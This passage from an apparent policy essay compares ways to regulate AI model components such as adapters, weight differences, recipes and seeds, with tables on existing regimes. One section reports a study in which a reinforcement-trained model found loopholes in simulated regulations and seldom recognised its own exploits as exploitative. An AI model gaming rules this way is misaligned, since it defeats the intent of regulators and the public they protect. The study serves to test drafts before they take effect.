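They also argue that some risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an important training method that a company guarded badly, and use it to build its own model. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or many small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. The stolen method is the valuable part of a recipe, so duties on companies can protect a recipe before it leaves the company, which rules about finished models cannot do.

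Regulating the company also makes disclosure simpler. A law that requires a report for every "new model" has to define that term, which is difficult when companies fine-tune, combine and extend existing models. A company rule could instead require the developer to report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in everything it trains or runs. A company that released a modest base model and a powerful adapter separately would have to report on both.

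In response to the objection that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries, Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts and regulators have long treated firms under common control as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law. Only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so an artificial division would be easy to spot. This argument is convincing for subsidiaries but not for independent firms that each do part of the work.

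A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend far less. The two authors reply that the leading companies would still need their own regime, because the newest risks would appear there first. For everyone else, they admit they "do not have any very good answer", beyond making critical infrastructure more resilient. A regime for the leading companies leaves out most distributors of adapters, and it may also leave out a company that catches up cheaply with distillation and published recipes.

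Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, raises a problem for both kinds of rule. If models keep learning after release, each user's copy may lose safeguards that the developer tested or gain new abilities. An insurance agent, for example, might gradually and unintentionally cause a fair model to discriminate. A duty on the developer would then cover only the model as released, while the agent would control the model but have little expertise.

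Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer first has to pass the compute threshold, and heavier duties then depend on its size, measured together with its affiliates over 36 months. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Both conditions must hold, so a developer that spent $3 billion on models it gives away and earned $40 million would not be large.

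The definition of an affiliate also needs fixing. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary", which read literally excludes a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. A court would probably reject that reading, but adding "directly or" would settle it. The bill is not law, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as referred to two House committees. A gap in a federal law could matter more than one in a state law because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the broader draft package includes a three-year override of state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, so states could not fill the gap.

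A government can also restrict a company by name. In 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an American model with covert queries and using controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctioning offenders and adding them to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to a company. This avoids the question of whether a distilled model is a derivative, but it doesn't recall any weights and may also hurt American firms that use them.

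### Controls on chips and hosts

Some rules apply where a few companies control something that many people need, which for recipes is computing power. The November 2026 rule on rented chips makes a large recipe harder to follow, but it does not affect adapters, seeds or modest training runs, and customers may be able to spread a large run among unrelated data centres. The rule places little burden on hobbyists and most researchers, but cloud companies have to investigate who owns their customers, and customers give up some privacy.

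Lawfare calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template", because Chinese developers narrowed the gap despite three years of restrictions. It says Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because price and free availability also affect which models people use, and nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got with unrestricted chips. It does show that limiting computing power does not keep strong base models, which adapters need, away from the public.

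There are few popular places to find adapters and weight differences. Civitai's ban seems to have made face adapters harder to find, even though copies moved elsewhere. Hacker and Holweg would extend duties like those in the EU's Digital Services Act to sites that host models. The sites would have to let people report harmful models and publish what they removed. A host can act on a file even when its maker is anonymous.

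Hosting rules are weakest when the item is text. A recipe can appear in a research paper and a seed in a forum comment, and a duty to search for either would make hosts censor ordinary publications. Even for model files, a host with millions of uploads that faces heavy fines will remove lawful work when in doubt. Large platforms can pay for reviewers and appeals, but a small archive that can't might close.

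### Rules on use and harm

A rule against publishing fake intimate images or carrying out a cyberattack applies however the offender got the model. It covers none of the four items, so research and sharing remain lawful, and splitting does not help anyone avoid it. Its weakness is that it applies only after someone has been harmed or nearly harmed, and the victim or the police must then identify the person responsible.

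Liability law adds pressure on developers and modifiers. Williams and colleagues note that it can deal with risks that no regulator predicted, but that victims rarely know enough about a model to prove carelessness. Courts also develop the law slowly. The revised EU directive eases the burden of proof in some cases. It covers death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data, but not discrimination or defamation. In 2013, Germany's highest civil court held that Google had to act once it knew that an automatic search suggestion violated someone's rights. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply the same idea to people who modify models. A modifier with no money can ignore liability, and compensation cannot undo a catastrophe.

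Broad rules on use can cost much more than rules on harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required all but small businesses to produce risk plans and impact assessments if they used AI in decisions with a "material impact" on access to jobs, loans and similar things. They argue that posting a job advertisement on social media could have triggered these requirements, since an algorithm decides who sees it. Legislators in at least a dozen other states proposed the same basic framework. Such broad rules on use also cannot help users whom the model itself deceives.

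### AI that looks for gaps in the law

All of these designs depend on wording, and AI models can search wording for gaps. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated sets of rules. For 32 of them, they took real regulations whose loopholes lawmakers or courts had later addressed, and removed the fixes. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a medium-sized open-weight model, to score well under each set, without telling it to look for loopholes. One task was to reach a destination by air as cheaply as possible. Another model simulated and scored the results of each plan, and after every round the program added clauses that forbade the tricks that had worked.

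The trained model found strategies matching 61% of the historical fixes, and 91% of its strategies matched a real one. A single airline plan exploited nine of the ten listed gaps. For drug patents, the model found the loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then the one the Supreme Court addressed in 2013, and then some that only unpassed bills would close.

When Liu and colleagues extended five of the simulations to 100 rounds, scores levelled off early, but the model kept finding new loopholes as clauses were added. Later loopholes often used the same mechanism as earlier ones, reworded to satisfy the new clause. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model found.

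Training added only seven points to this result, since the same number of plans from the untrained model matched 54% of the historical fixes. The loopholes behind those fixes were public, so the model may have read about them. On rules invented for the experiment, the trained model found 52% of the planted gaps, no better than the best of the simpler methods. AI was also used to simulate the institutions and to judge which strategies matched, and the judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 pairs. Even so, finding half the gaps in an unfamiliar set of rules would be useful to anyone trying to avoid them.

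In August 2025, *Legal Zero-Days* concluded that models at the time might not reliably find serious legal gaps. Today's best models are far stronger than those in either study. Jakob Stenseke, who studies ethical AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Science* that if he were a policymaker, he would care about this "more than anything right now", according to ThePrint.

Governments were slow to close loopholes even when only people were searching for them. Congress took 12 years to respond to the shrimp-machine ruling. After the United States restricted exports of fast chips in October 2022, Nvidia designed versions for China that stayed under the limits, and BIS took a year to tighten those limits. There is also far more legal text to search now. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in American states in 2025, of which almost 150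 became law.

Drafters have one advantage, because they can search for loopholes before a rule takes effect. Liu and colleagues recommend this, with human experts checking the results. Just asking a model for loopholes may not be enough. In their tests, direct requests often led to refusals, and the model recognised only 37% of its own loopholes as exploitative when asked to review them. BIS could run this search on its definition of linked data centres while it is still taking comments.

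The experiment also suggests that rules should not list forbidden file types, because that encourages people to create new ones, as the sparse patch shows for a rule on weight differences. A rule based on what a file does, or what somebody made it for, is harder to avoid, but it leaves honest people less certain of what is allowed and gives officials more discretion, which raises free-speech problems. The EU combines a numerical threshold with a power to designate models below it, which seems a sensible compromise. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if smaller models became dangerous.

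### What each design and each regime covers

The designs fail in different cases, so a legislature could combine several. For adapters, for example, hosting duties complement purpose tests because the host can act when nobody can find the maker.

| Design | Items it covers | Main way round it | Where most of the cost falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Derivative clause | Adapter, weight difference, seed | Distillation, or leaving some training to the recipient | Everyone who adapts open models, unless the rule exempts public ones |
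| Adding up compute | Rarely any, as most take little compute | Small changes with large effects | The last firm in a chain, which needs everyone's figures |
| Ease of completion | Adapter, weight difference, seed, cheap recipes | One capable recipient finishes the work for all | Open research and speech |
| Purpose or function | All four, with evidence | Hiding the purpose | Safety researchers who study harmful modifications |
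| Duties on modifiers | Adapter, weight difference, seed | Anonymity, or a lenient self-assessment | Small firms and hobbyists |
| Duties on the original developer | Adapter, weight difference and seed, indirectly | Using subsidiaries, or modifying weights already public | Open releases |
| Duties on the company | Its own parts and secret recipes | Spending too little to qualify | A few large companies |
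| Control of chips and hosts | Large recipes through chips, adapters and weight differences through hosts | Smaller clusters, foreign hosts | Cloud customers and small hosts |
| Use and harm | None directly | Anonymity | Victims, since the law acts late, and businesses if the rule is broad |

Existing regimes use only some of these designs. The last table shows how they treat each item when somebody distributes it separately.

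| Regime | Adapter | Weight difference | Recipe | Seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls: entry 4E091 (removed in November 2026), for closed models above 10^26 | Covered | Unclear | Uncovered | Unclear, probably uncovered |
| Export controls: the US list since then | Uncovered | Uncovered | Uncovered, though the chips needed to follow it may require a licence | Uncovered |
| Compute thresholds: EU guidelines, for a modifier | Uncovered below one third of the original compute, unclear above it | The same | Uncovered until somebody trains the model | Uncovered in practice |
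| Compute thresholds: California's SB 53, for a modifier | Uncovered, unless the modifier's own compute passes 10^26 | The same | Uncovered | Uncovered in practice |
| Licences: Gemma 1 to 3 | Covered | Covered | Uncovered, though the base model it uses is covered | Unclear |
| Licences: Llama 3.2 | Unclear, probably covered | Unclear, probably covered | Uncovered, though the base model it uses is covered | Unclear |
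| Output rules: US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Uncovered | Uncovered | Uncovered | Uncovered |
| Output rules: EU duty to mark AI content | Uncovered | Uncovered | Uncovered | Uncovered |
| Tool offences: British law on image generators, if made for a banned use | Covered | Covered | Covered for child abuse images, unclear for intimate images of adults | Covered |
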